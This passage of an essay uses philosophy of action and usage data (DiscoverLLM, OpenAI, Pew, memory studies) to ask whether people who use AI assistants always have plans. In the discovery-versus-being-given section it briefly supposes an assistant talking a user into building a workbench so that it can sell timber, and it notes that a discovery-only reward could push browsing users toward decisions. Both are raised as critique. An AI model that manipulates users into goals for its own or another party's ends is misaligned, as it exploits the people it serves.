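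Cariani offers the theorist some further support by counting the choice of a conversation topic, and of when to leave it, as planning behaviour. That could bring even a chat about the rain within the model, if the user is working round to something they would like to discuss. But a person can plan to change the subject without having any plan for what the other party should say about the new one. And many sessions have no plan at all, like that of the user who was waiting for a file to upload. (Someone who browses in order to decide on something has a plan that is still incomplete, which is a different matter.)

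### Policies and habits

A theorist who says that "I look up what puzzles me" covers the octopus question has to show that it is a policy. According to Owens, a policy is an intention to do a certain type of thing in certain circumstances, such as running every lunchtime. People adopt policies for reasons that favour the whole pattern, such as their health, and a policy leads them to set some considerations aside. The runner ignores a summer shower but thinks again in a tropical storm. If he learns that running is likely to give him a seizure, it no longer makes sense for him to carry on just because it is his policy.

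A habit can produce the same behaviour without any such intention. In Owens's example, someone goes for a walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to get away from work and on Wednesday to escape a family row, and by Friday is in the habit of a daily walk. They never decided to walk every day, and the walks need not share a reason. Owens even thinks that people can act intentionally from habit when they see no good in what they are doing. His example is a man who keeps his trunks on at a nudist beach, thinking only that he doesn't go naked in public. Philosophers who hold that people always act for the sake of some good will reject this description, but they can still distinguish deciding on a pattern of behaviour from falling into one.

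Most people who look up what puzzles them probably formed the habit without deciding to. They have a phone in their pocket, a question occurs to them, and they ask. Calling this habit a policy would be as doubtful as saying that Bratman's ball-catcher has a general intention about flying objects.

Some people do have such a policy, though. Someone who nodded along for years when colleagues said "amortise" might resolve never to let a puzzle pass again. Their octopus question then carries out a real intention, but that intention only concerns whether to ask, so the answer should be the same as for anyone else who is curious. A policy makes a difference when it also affects what the person needs from the answer. Someone who has resolved always to guess before looking something up doesn't want the figure in the first line, and someone who has resolved never to trust a number without a source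 needs to see the source. It would help an assistant to know about either policy, but it can't infer them from the fact that the user asked a question.

### What thin ends are good for

The charge of emptiness goes too far if it implies that thin ends never help. Dennett points out that a chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. Someone who assumes that the player wants to win often can't predict the move, but can rule out most of the legal ones. A thin end can narrow down the answers to a request in a similar way.

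"Write a poem about my grandmother's toaster" could come from someone who wants to laugh or from someone whose grandmother has just died. The right tone depends heavily on which it is, and the wording doesn't settle that. Thin ends, such as wanting company or wanting to play, can also guide length and pace. Someone who wants to find something out should get the answer first, without a long introduction. Someone who wants company will probably prefer a short reply that leaves room for their own, and someone who wants to play a guessing game needs the assistant to take one turn at a time.

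An assistant can also stop looking for further reasons when it reaches a thin end. Dennett lists entertainment among people's basic desires, along with survival and comfort, and notes that people normally stop asking "Why?" once one of these is named. Alvarez finds a similar idea in Anscombe, who held that when people want something for its own sake, saying what they see in it puts an end to the question "What for?" This undercuts the theorist's proposal that the assistant should keep looking. If the assistant knows that the user wants the toaster poem because it would be funny, it has reached the end of the explanation and has no reason to ask about the occasion.

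None of this guidance requires a plan. The goal of amusement rules out a few answers, but an assistant can account for that by attributing the goal to the user, without assuming that the user also has a structure of intentions to fill in. A solemn elegy for a toaster lost at sea might be the funniest poem, so even the guidance on tone is loose.

The theorist's replies therefore defeat the version of the objection that says many users have no end of any kind. That claim is either false or depends on a definition of acting for a reason that makes no difference to an assistant. Premise 2 survives in a narrower form, which is that many requests belong to no plan that would help anyone decide what to say, beyond setting the tone, length and pace. Premise 3 must also be narrowed, because attributing a thin end to someone is usually harmless. If an assistant guesses that a user who asked for a poem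 about a toaster wants to laugh, it still writes about the toaster. A more specific guess, such as that the user has a colleague named Brian who is about to retire, leads it to write about Brian instead.

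## What if the user's goal takes shape during the conversation?

Suppose Ruth's daughter has moved out, and one evening Ruth types "What do people do with a spare bedroom?" She doesn't intend to change the room. The assistant suggests a study, a lodger, a gym or a workshop. She replies that she couldn't stand a lodger, asks what people make in workshops, and lingers over a paragraph about mending clocks. An hour later she is asking how deep a workbench should be. That last request is a step in a plan and the first one wasn't, but it's hard to say which message began the plan.

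A user has an *unformed intent* when they start with at most a rough direction and settle what they want only by seeing possibilities. Ruth started this way, and whoever wrote about moving to Portugal may be in the same condition. Such users have no plan behind their first message for the planning theorist to serve, but they may leave with one, so the critic can't treat them as merely curious.

### Ends that arise in the course of action

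The philosopher John Dewey thought that people get most of their ends in roughly this way. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argues that an end is an *end-in-view*, a consequence someone foresees and uses to direct what they are doing now. In his example, people first throw things without aiming. They notice the result, like it, and start to aim, and later they make targets to make throwing more interesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes the same sequence in a newborn, who at first cries with no end in view, is fed, and learns to cry for food.

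Dewey thinks an attractive idea becomes an end only when someone begins to work out the means. People daydreamed about flying long before anyone studied how a bird stays up, and he doesn't count those early daydreams as aims. Even an aim is at first "a mere tentative sketch", he writes in *Aims in Education*, and acting on it usually reveals something the person had overlooked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who comes to a deep ditch on her way to a lake. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, and she has poor balance. Looking into the means may therefore change her end, because she may decide that the lake isn't so attractive after all.

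One might object that the walker was only applying a preference she already had, to avoid injury. Dewey accepts that deliberation always takes some likings for granted, but denies that they settle the result. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man who normally cares more about price than style needs a suit for interviews that could lead to a much better paid job. He can't work out from his usual priorities how much style should count this time, so he has to decide with the suits in front of him. Dewey seems right. Ruth brought plenty of likings to the conversation, perhaps for quiet and small machinery, but they did not amount to an intention to mend clocks.

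A planning theorist can accept most of this, since the people Bratman describes also reconsider when they learn that something won't work. The start of the process is harder to fit into the theory, because the person is already acting but doesn't yet have a goal to revise.

### Wanting to have an end

Some people start exploring with the goal of making up their minds. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, calls this a *maieutic end*, after the Greek idea of teaching as midwifery. It is an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She achieves this end when she decides to become a surgeon.

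Schmidtz argues that Kate can choose surgery in order to have a career and still pursue it for its own sake, because the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it. He may have cultivated his own love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but that doesn't mean he will stop wanting to write when he retires. If Kate wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But if she chose surgery in order to settle on a career, she has met that goal by choosing, and she can still want to be a surgeon afterward.

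This gives the planning theorist a good reply. Suppose Ruth had resolved to decide by the end of the month what to do with the room. Her question would then be a step towards deciding, and her intention would pass the working test for attributing a plan. Because of it, she would look for ways to compare the options, reject a reply that assumed she wanted a gym and listed the equipment, and look elsewhere if the first list was dull. We should then count her request as part of a plan. The assistant could infer from the plan that it should show her possibilities, but not which of them to favour.

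But Ruth hadn't resolved anything. She was idly wondering what other people do, and the clocks caught her interest. Schmidtz himself allows that some people are gripped by an end without choosing it. So the reply covers people who are trying to decide, but not those who stumble on something they want.

### Is it just a partial plan?

The theorist might say instead that Ruth has a very incomplete plan. But a partial plan of Bratman's kind has a settled end and leaves only the means open. If someone plans to buy a book, for example, a friend can help by comparing two routes to the shop. Ruth hasn't settled on an end yet, so nobody can say whether a workbench or a bunk bed is the better means.

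Perhaps she has a vaguer end, such as making good use of the room. Vague ends can be useful. Schmidtz describes someone who wants aerobic exercise and has to choose between a two-mile run and a stationary bicycle. They can ask which is easier on the knees, which takes less time, and whether the bicycle will disturb the neighbours. Their end already limits the choice to forms of exercise, whereas "making good use of the room" fits a lodger, a gym and a quiet place to sit equally well, so it is close to a thin end. The difference is one of degree, though. Someone who needs a speech for a wedding on Saturday but has no idea what tone to take has a partly settled end, and the theorist is right to call that a partial plan.

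Treating Ruth's early remarks as parts of a plan would also be a mistake, because she isn't committed to them. If she said a workshop sounds nice and the assistant took this as settled, it would stop mentioning the alternatives, even though the lodger is the only one she has ruled out.

### Plans that people find afterwards

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a more sweeping criticism of planning models while studying a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system's designers assumed that what people do reflects an underlying plan. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) argues that people use plans as resources for thinking about what to do or explaining what they did, but that plans don't determine the course of the action itself. She compares a plan to a map. A traveller also has to look at the ground, and nobody could work out from the map alone how the traveller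 used it.

Her best-known example, taken from earlier anthropologists, contrasts two navigators. The European charts a course and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and responds to the wind, waves and stars as he goes. He can point to the island at any moment but can't describe his course. This is a good argument against the view that action requires a detailed plan in advance, but Bratman doesn't hold that view. Thomas Gladwin, who studied the Trukese navigators, allowed that the intention to reach a particular island could be called a plan, and on Bratman's account it is one. The navigator also differs from Ruth because he knows where he is going.

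Another of Suchman's observations fits Ruth much better. People often don't know in advance what they want to bring about. When they come across something they like, they identify it as what they had been working towards "all along".

Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel that shows how readily people find a purpose in a series of events. Students asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and someone they took to be a counsellor answered from another room. The answers were random, but the students found coherent advice in them. When two answers conflicted, they decided that the counsellor had changed his mind after learning more, or had some deeper purpose.

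Anyone who reads Ruth's conversation knowing how it ended could do the same. Her dislike of lodgers will look like a way of clearing the room for a workshop, and the question about what people make there will look like the next step. Ruth may come to see it that way herself. But this neat sequence doesn't prove that she had a plan, because people find neat sequences even in random answers.

This is a problem about evidence. Plans can still shape action in advance, as when Marta's dinner ruled out a trip to the coast before anyone had looked back and made sense of the weekend. But to show that a user had a plan, we need evidence that doesn't depend on knowing how things turned out.

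### Training an assistant to help goals form

*DiscoverLLM* treats unformed intent as something designers can train an assistant to handle. This training requires a record of what the user has worked out so far, which nobody can observe directly in a real person. The researchers therefore used a language model to simulate a user and fixed in advance everything that user would turn out to want.

They took these wants from finished works, such as stories posted on Reddit. A language model lists a story's specific features, makes them more general in stages, and arranges the results in trees. For example, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which branches into "a cat" and "indoors". An average work produces about 27 wants, spread over five or six trees. The simulated user starts with only a few of the most general ones, so it might ask for a story with an animal in it.

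Each reply from the assistant can reveal more of the user's tree of intents. The user can't discover the "cat" intent before the "pet" intent, although a single reply may reveal both. A reply reveals an intent immediately if it asks about it directly ("Should it be a cat?") or contains a draft that satisfies it.

Near misses also help the user discover an intent. Each intent has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each related but wrong option lowers it by 0.25. Suppose the threshold for the cat is 0.6. A draft about a dog lowers it to 0.35. If the next reply offers a rabbit and a parrot, their combined 0.5 exceeds the remaining 0.35, and the cat changes from "undiscovered" to "emerging". The user can now hint at the kind of pet they want but can't name it. The threshold then resets, and further near misses can make the cat fully discovered.

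The assistant earns one point for each intent a reply reveals and loses up to one point if the reply is too long. In most of the training, the penalty began after 250 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) and reached a full point at 1,250. The researchers used these scores to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They tried several training methods, such as having the model imitate high-scoring conversations or teaching it to prefer the better of two replies.

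They compared the results with three baselines: the original models, the original models with an instruction to help users discover what they want, and CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to collaborate through follow-up and clarifying questions. Each test conversation lasted five turns. The discovery score is the percentage of intents that the user discovered, leaving out those that every model revealed and those that none did. These are the highest scores in each group:

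| Task | Llama, best baseline | Llama, best trained | Qwen, best baseline | Qwen, best trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

Training helped in five of the six comparisons, by between about two and seven points. These figures use the best training recipe for each task, which favors the trained models a little because no single recipe was best on every task. The gains held up when the researchers changed the simulated user, for example by having a different language model play it. But helping the user discover more did not guarantee a good result. When the researchers asked each model for a finished work at the end, even the best model satisfied fewer than 40% of the most specific intents.

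The trained models did better mainly by changing how they responded to vague feedback. In one conversation, the user wanted a story about a corporate fugitive who is really the chief executive, but was unsure about the setting. The original Qwen model kept revising details of the same draft. The trained one offered three different versions, which helped the user realize they wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology. Offering alternatives at every turn didn't work well either, because a user sometimes has to see one idea developed before noticing what else they want. Results were weaker in technical writing, which the researchers think is because the trained models varied conventions that all the articles shared.

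### Why clarifying questions failed

Llama did worse when told to help users discover their intents. Its score for drawing fell from 45.6 to 40.0, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. CollabLLM had the same problem. For example, a user who knows only that they want a pet other than a cat can't answer "What type of pet?" Given the same instruction as Llama, Qwen offered concrete options, and its scores mostly rose.

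The questions that failed were open-ended. The question "Should it be a cat?" works because it suggests a possibility to the user. This difference matters for deciding when an assistant should ask for clarification.

However, the researchers built this failure into the simulation by forbidding simulated users to state anything they hadn't discovered. A real person who is asked "What kind of tone do you want?" may think for a moment and come up with an answer, and the question would then have helped them form their intent. The results show that open questions are useless to someone who can't answer them, but not how often people are in that position.

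The study with real people doesn't settle this either. The researchers asked 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen: the original, the one with the extra instruction, or a trained one. Since Qwen tends to respond to the instruction by offering options, the study never properly tested open questions. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the instructed version. The percentages fit groups of 25, in which case the trained model's lead over the original is one person. The trained model did get high ratings earlier in the conversation, and people finished at least as quickly with it. Some said it had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

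Participants also had a task to complete and a list of topics to choose from. They may not have known what tone they wanted, but they knew they were writing a poem, so they were more like the wedding guest with a speech to write than like Ruth.

### What the simulated user can't do

*DiscoverLLM* assumes that the tree exists before the conversation starts. The user doesn't know about the cat but is already disposed to want it, and no reply can add a branch. *DiscoverLLM* acknowledges that users who start with no direction may form their intents entirely through the interaction, which would give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. The simulation can't represent that influence. It treats the features of a finished story as what the user was going to want all along, a habit of thought that Suchman criticised. In this setting, an assistant gains nothing by talking the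 user into a parrot, but it doesn't learn that doing so would be wrong.

The researchers also assume that users never drop an intent once they have discovered it. They checked this against the 75 real conversations and found a clear reversal in only four, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. This supports the assumption for short writing tasks, which took people about 15 minutes on average. It is weaker evidence about decisions where reaching the goal takes a lot of effort or sacrifice, since that gives people reasons to change their minds. Dewey's walker gave up on the lake when she saw the log, whereas the simulated user would still want to go.

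A third limitation is that a reply that reveals no intent gets no reward, however much the user enjoyed it. Suppose Ruth had read about other people's spare rooms for an hour, laughed at a few of them and left hers as it was. The conversation would have failed by this measure, although nothing went wrong from her point of view. An assistant trained only on this reward would have an incentive to push people who are browsing towards a decision.

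Other designers also expect users to have goals. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat interface that infers a user's goals from their messages, merges them as they change, and shows how well each reply meets them. In a study with 20 people, those who used it on a writing task spent less time and effort reaching their goals. This would help someone with several requirements to keep track of, but it could turn Ruth's passing remark about workshops into an item on a list with a progress mark beside it.

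### Discovering a goal and being given one

A user *discovers* a goal when a possibility suits inclinations they already had, and would have suited them no matter who mentioned it. An assistant *gives* a user a goal when the user adopts it because of how the assistant presents it, and would have taken up some other suggestion just as readily. In many cases between these two, people are like the man buying a suit: they construct a goal for their own reasons, but weren't already inclined towards it.

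It doesn't matter much who thought of the goal first. Ruth might never have considered mending clocks if the assistant hadn't brought it up, but she could still have discovered that she wanted to. *Aims in Education* suggests a better sign of whether the goal is hers. Dewey says that an aim imposed from outside is rigid, whereas one that grows out of an activity changes as the person learns more. If Ruth finds that a bench won't fit under the window and rethinks the whole idea, she is treating it as her own. This isn't conclusive, because people can also sensibly adjust a project that someone talked them into.

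An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could record people's interests, then have an assistant suggest uses for a spare room, randomly varying which suggestions each person sees, their order, and how warmly the assistant describes them. If most people choose whatever comes first or sounds most appealing, the assistant is giving them goals. But if those who already own small screwdrivers choose the workshop wherever it appears on the list, they are discovering a goal. Researchers need to record interests first because people may later remember having wanted the result all along.

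Evidence from a single user is weaker but still useful. If Ruth turned down model trains and furniture-making before she chose clocks, her refusals suggest a preference that the assistant didn't create. The evidence would be stronger if she returned to the idea a week later without a reminder, or chose it again from a different list.

We would learn much less from her satisfaction afterwards. Schmidtz (2025), in *Assumptions in Decision Science*, observes that people tend to become the sort of people for whom their choices make sense. After a year of mending clocks, Ruth might love the work however she came to it. The same caution applies to the people who felt that the trained model had anticipated their thoughts, since Garfinkel's students might have said the same about random answers.

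Being given a goal isn't always bad, and friends often give each other goals. But the planning model provides no grounds for objecting when it is bad, because the model's standard for help is how well it serves the user's plan. If an assistant talks Ruth into building a workbench in order to sell timber, it can then serve her plan as well as any other assistant could.

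## How much use of AI assistants is playful, curious or exploratory?

The "many" in the objection's second premise could mean a large number of requests or a large share of them. A large number is much easier to show, because people send assistants so many messages that even a rare kind of request arrives millions of times a day. Designers need to know the share, because an assistant that always looks for a plan will seldom go wrong if one request in fifty belongs to none, but will go wrong about half the time if one in two does. To find out, researchers have sorted the messages people send, and pollsters have asked people what they use assistants for.

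### What people send to ChatGPT

Economists at OpenAI and David Deming of Harvard published the largest study of messages in September 2025. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts without reading any of them, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. A language model sorted the messages, using the earlier part of each conversation as context. It put 49% of messages under Asking, 40% under Doing and 11% under Expressing, which covers anything that is neither a question nor a task. About 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from roughly half in mid-2024.

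People make plenty of plans outside work, such as Marta's dinner, so a critic can't simply count the non-work messages as evidence for premise 2. OpenAI's published instructions for the classifier give "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message that is probably not part of work. Someone who asks that may well be planning to treat a pimple before a party.

The figures by topic seem to support the planning theorist's view. Greetings and chit-chat make up about 2% of messages. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% and games and role-play at only 0.4%. It concludes that most users treat ChatGPT as a tool.

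However, the topic labels record what kind of help a person wants, so a lot of play isn't labelled as games. A poem about a toaster goes under writing, along with edited emails, and a picture of one goes under multimedia. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that the games category also includes people who treat the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend", and some of them may not think of it as a game. Chit-chat has the most promising definition, which the blogger Stephen Downes quotes as friendly talk "without a specific informational goal". But that also describes a greeting from a user who already plans to paste in a tenancy agreement.

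### How idle questions became decision support

Asking is the largest category, and it combines practical questions with curious ones. In a passage that National Review quotes, the economists define it as seeking information or clarification "to inform a decision". That fits the octopus owner with a cracked aquarium, but not someone who is merely curious about octopuses. Both will get the same label, though, because the classifier's instructions also cover questions whose answers would just leave the user "better informed". One example in those instructions is "Who was president after Lincoln?", which few people would need to know to make a decision.

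These questions can reasonably share one category, but it is a mistake to describe the whole category as help with decisions, because that treats every idle question as a step towards a decision. OpenAI then cites the size of the category as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser.

OpenAI has since described the Asking category differently. Its *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, calls use outside work "more exploratory" because Asking is the largest category there. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, defines Asking without mentioning decisions. The new definition is an improvement, but the evidence for "exploratory" is no better than it was for "decision support", since nobody asked the users. Other researchers have adopted the scheme with the same ambiguity, for example in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026).

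Doing and Expressing have the same problem. In each category, people with a plan and people without one can send identical messages:

| Message | Likely category | A sender with a plan | A sender without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How long can an octopus survive out of water?" | Asking | The owner of a cracked aquarium | Someone who is curious |
| "Write a poem about my toaster as a sea captain" | Doing | Someone making a retirement card | Someone who wants a laugh |
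| "Morning. Raining again here." | Expressing | Someone leading up to a question about a leaking roof | Someone who wants company |

Image requests, part of the 7.8% of messages that OpenAI counted as multimedia in the second quarter of 2026, are just as ambiguous. Someone might want a product picture for a coffee brand or, for fun, a picture of a toaster in a captain's hat.

### What people tell pollsters

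In a February 2026 survey, 25% of US adults said they use chatbots for fun or entertainment, compared with 42% who use them to search for information, 24% to create or edit images or videos, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts use for fun at 33% among adults under 30 and 36% among those aged 30 to 49, but only 7% among those aged 65 and over. An assistant that misreads playful requests will therefore mostly be misreading people under 50.

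These are shares of people, including those who never use a chatbot. The question was whether someone *ever* uses a chatbot for fun, so a person who once asked for a limerick counts as much as someone who uses one for fun every night.

Pew's percentages count people, so they would be the same whether play made up almost none of the messages or most of them. Among 100 adults who match Pew's figures, 42 use chatbots to search and 25 use them for fun. If the 42 each search ten times a day and the 25 each send one playful message a month, play accounts for about 0.2% of the searches and playful messages combined. If the 42 instead search once a day and the 25 send twenty playful messages every evening, play accounts for 92%.

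In Britain, Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among those who used assistants at least weekly, 14% used them for role-play at least occasionally, 24.9% for deep and meaningful conversation, and 31% for personal and emotional support. About 91% used them as practical tools. (The participants came from an online panel and were probably more at home with technology than most people.)

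The five purposes offered in the survey did not include fun or curiosity. The survey listed "factual searches" as an example of using an assistant as a practical tool, so someone who looked up octopuses out of curiosity would have had to call this practical. The 91% therefore includes an unknown amount of use driven by idle curiosity, as does the Asking category.

### Newer logs

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses categories that sound closer to playful, curious or exploratory use. In December 2025, the researchers studied new users of Agnes AI, an assistant from Singapore, and classified the first message each user sent during the study, leaving out those with no content, such as "asdfgh". Of the remaining 9,092 users, about 44% opened with a task, 36% with something social, and 21% with what the researchers call knowledge exploration.

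The social share is much larger than ChatGPT's 2% for chit-chat, but the two figures are hard to compare. The social share comes from the opening messages of newcomers, who may say hello just to see what happens. The social category is also wider than chit-chat, since it includes emotional expression and role-play. The researchers' example of a social session is a user who discusses a personal problem and asks for advice, perhaps while deciding whether to leave a job. "Knowledge exploration" means seeking information, explanations or ideas, so it too covers both the curious person and the octopus owner.

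Li and colleagues randomly gave each user either a warm, engaging persona or a concise, neutral one, both running on the same model. Among users who had opened with something social, those with the warm persona had 49.4% more later sessions than those with the neutral one. Among users who had opened with a task, the increase was 12.2%. How much sociable use an assistant gets therefore depends partly on how its designers make it talk, so a share measured on one product may not hold for another, or for the same product a year later.

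*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained classifier to sort more than 1.8 million messages from between 2023 and 2025 into categories including coding, content creation, information-seeking and "No Request", which covers messages such as greetings and incomplete inputs. "No Request" is a poor measure of requests that don't belong to a plan. It excludes the toaster poem, which is a request, and would include half a tenancy agreement pasted in by accident.

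They also considered separating learning from advice-seeking, but decided against it because both are ways of seeking information. That made sense for evaluating answers, but the distinction they dropped is close to the one needed to separate idle questions from the rest. Even the broad category of information-seeking varied a lot by source, making up 42% of one collection of messages and 74% of another.

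The most informative of these studies is one in which somebody read the conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whom they recruited through a site for paid online tasks. The histories contain 202,590 conversations. Between late 2022 and early 2026, the share in which people mainly expressed themselves grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth in every country. Individuals changed too. Comparing each person's first three active months with their last three, the expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points on average. (This fifth isn't comparable with OpenAI's 11%, because they counted whole conversations and defined Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections.)

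There is a strong reason not to treat Expressing as a measure of unplanful use, though a critic could easily take this growth as support for premise 2. One of the researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations and found hardly any that consisted only of emotional expression. Nearly all contained a request for information, advice or a task, and the request was about what the person had disclosed. In one, a Nigerian user had paid a large sum to an online seller who then went silent, and wanted to know what to do. This user was venting, and presumably also meant to get the money back. Only one person read the conversations, and the reading wasn't designed to produce percentages.

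The "casual queries" category in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) comes close to the right definition. The paper describes an experiment in which some participants could chat with an AI assistant, and it defines casual queries as informal and sometimes playful talk "without a clear goal beyond conversation". But here too, a language model applied the label afterwards, with no more access to a participant's goals than any other reader of the prompt.

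### What the figures can and can't bound

Let *a*, *d* and *e* be the fractions of Asking, Doing and Expressing messages that belong to no plan. Using OpenAI's 2025 figures, the overall share of such messages, *U*, is:

*U* = 0.49*a* + 0.40*d* + 0.11*e*

Nobody has measured *a*, *d* or *e*, the fractions of Asking, Doing and Expressing that belong to no plan. If they are 10%, 10% and 50%, *U* is about 14%. If they are 50%, 20% and 50%, *U* is 38%. Both sets of guesses are plausible and consistent with the logs.

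In the formula, moving *e* from none to all changes the total by only 11 points, while doing the same for *a* changes it by 49. The uncertainty therefore comes far more from how many questions are idle than from chat and role-play, which get most of the attention.

Rough estimates of the share run from about 2% to 70%, which is too wide a range to guide a designer. If every work message belongs to a plan, at most about 70% of messages remain. Coursework presumably belongs to plans too. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country were neither work nor coursework, so the ceiling for their participants is a little lower. Chit-chat and games together make up 2.4%, but even that is too high for a floor if some of those users are checking the connection or practising their Spanish.

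At 2.5 billion messages a day, 2.4% is 60 million. If only half of those belong to no plan, that is still 30 million a day, so Premise 2 is true if "many" means a large number.

The narrower version of the premise covers more messages because it also includes requests whose plan makes no difference to the answer, like the pub quiz writer's question. It also covers some work messages, such as an office worker's question about the capital of Australia, so the 70% ceiling doesn't apply.

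### When researchers asked people why

Researchers had the same difficulty with earlier tools, and some dealt with it by asking users about their motives. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (Singer et al., 2017) reports a short survey of people who were reading the English Wikipedia, with almost 30,000 responses. Readers could give more than one motive. About a quarter wanted to learn for its own sake and about a fifth were bored or exploring at random, while only around one in ten had a personal decision to make.

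The researchers also matched the survey answers to Wikipedia's server logs and found that bored readers tended to move quickly through long chains of articles. The logs helped them correct for some kinds of reader being more likely to respond.

These percentages don't carry over to assistants, because an encyclopedia is easy to browse and can't do tasks such as rewriting an email. But they show that idle reading can be common on a site whose logs record only that someone looked something up. If a fifth of Asking messages were like the bored readers' visits, those messages would make up about 10% of all ChatGPT messages, nearly as much as the whole Expressing category.

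*Casual-leisure Searching* (Wilson and Elsweiler, 2010) draws on diaries kept by television viewers and tweets in which people described their own searches. Some people searched to pass the time or enjoy themselves, and cared little whether they found anything. These sources can't show how common such searches are, since people tweet about what they think is worth telling, but they do show that a search can go well without producing a result. A search log would probably record such a search as a failure.

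### A study that would settle the share

A developer could survey users of an assistant much as Singer and colleagues surveyed Wikipedia readers. It would pick messages at random and, after the user presses send but before the reply appears, ask, "Is this for something else you're doing or planning to do?" The user could answer yes and say what, answer no, or say that they don't know yet, as Ruth might have said when she asked about spare bedrooms. The timing matters because the reply could give the user a goal, and people readily find a purpose in what they have already done.

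Surveys of why people use AI assistants should allow for mixed motives. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first asked 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, to pick one main purpose from companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity. The responses indicated that people often had several, so the researchers had participants rate each purpose separately in the follow-up survey. Someone who wants a poem for a retirement card can also want to laugh at it.

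Asking the question might change what people do. In the card experiments by Kim and colleagues, people who had to predict their own curiosity probably indulged it less. The developer should therefore compare what people send after seeing the question with what similar users send without seeing it. It should also expect uneven response rates, because a parent checking the dose of a medicine will dismiss the question, while someone killing time may welcome it. The result would then exaggerate idle use unless the developer corrected for this.

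To test the narrower premise, the developer needs a second step. When a user says that a request is part of a plan, the assistant could write one answer that uses this information and one that doesn't, and the user could pick one without knowing which was which. If quiz writers have no preference but octopus owners strongly prefer the answer that uses the information, the developer learns which plans are worth knowing about.

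The study would need a manageable number of responses. If the true share is near 20%, estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 6,150 messages (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.01²). It would take more if several came from the same person, because one person's messages tend to be alike. The developer would also need to repeat the study after any change to the assistant's persona, because Agnes's sociable users had many more sessions with the warmer persona.

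## What goes wrong when an assistant supplies a goal, or misses one?

Even if half of all questions to assistants are idle, an assistant that looks for plans behind them might do little harm. Under premise 3, it will supply goals its users don't have, and under premise 4, those goals will make its help worse. Whether the help gets worse depends on how the assistant's guess changes the answer.

A wrong guess about a user's goal sometimes does no harm. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to describe the three most likely kinds of person behind a message. For a message asking about the deadline for a research degree in Hong Kong, a small model gave a probability of 0.6 to a student or someone helping one, 0.3 to an educational adviser and 0.1 to someone with a general interest. All three would want the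 date, so the assistant could guess wrong about who was asking and still help by giving it.

### Answers bent towards a project that doesn't exist

Suppose a user asks an assistant, out of curiosity, how long an octopus can survive out of water. The assistant has a note that the user once asked about filters for a goldfish tank, so it explains how to move an octopus into a home aquarium, warns that the octopus will eat the goldfish, and doesn't give the survival time until the fourth paragraph. The user has to search for the answer among advice for a project they don't have.

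Developers call such notes memory, and using them doesn't reliably improve answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, but for one of them it also received nine notes about the person. When the model was told to use the notes where relevant, people preferred the answer written with them in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without them in 41.9%. When it was told to use them whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Assuming more about the user than the question established counted against an answer, whether the guess was about their goals or something else, such as their job or diet.

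These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers picked the pairs in which the notes had changed the answer most. People's preferences also wavered, and ten participants who repeated some comparisons three days later favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The study also found that a language model, which developers often use to judge answers, chose the answer written with the notes more often than people did. Where people had a clear preference, they chose that answer 45% of the time, while the model chose it 67% of the time. A developer who trained an assistant with such a judge would sometimes reward personal touches that users didn't want.

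*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used constructed questions that call for no personal information. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored almost 100 out of 100 for leaving personal details out. With any one of four memory systems attached, it scored between 38 and 78. Another language model did the scoring. The near-perfect score is unsurprising because a model without memories has none to misuse. It is more revealing that the memory systems retrieved notes even when none was relevant to the question.

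### Exploration that ends too early

Someone who types "Tell me about moving to Portugal" after seeing a poster might receive a list of visa types, a paragraph on tax numbers and a question about their moving date. The information could all be accurate, but the reply treats the move as settled. If they were wondering what life there is like, they learn only about the paperwork.

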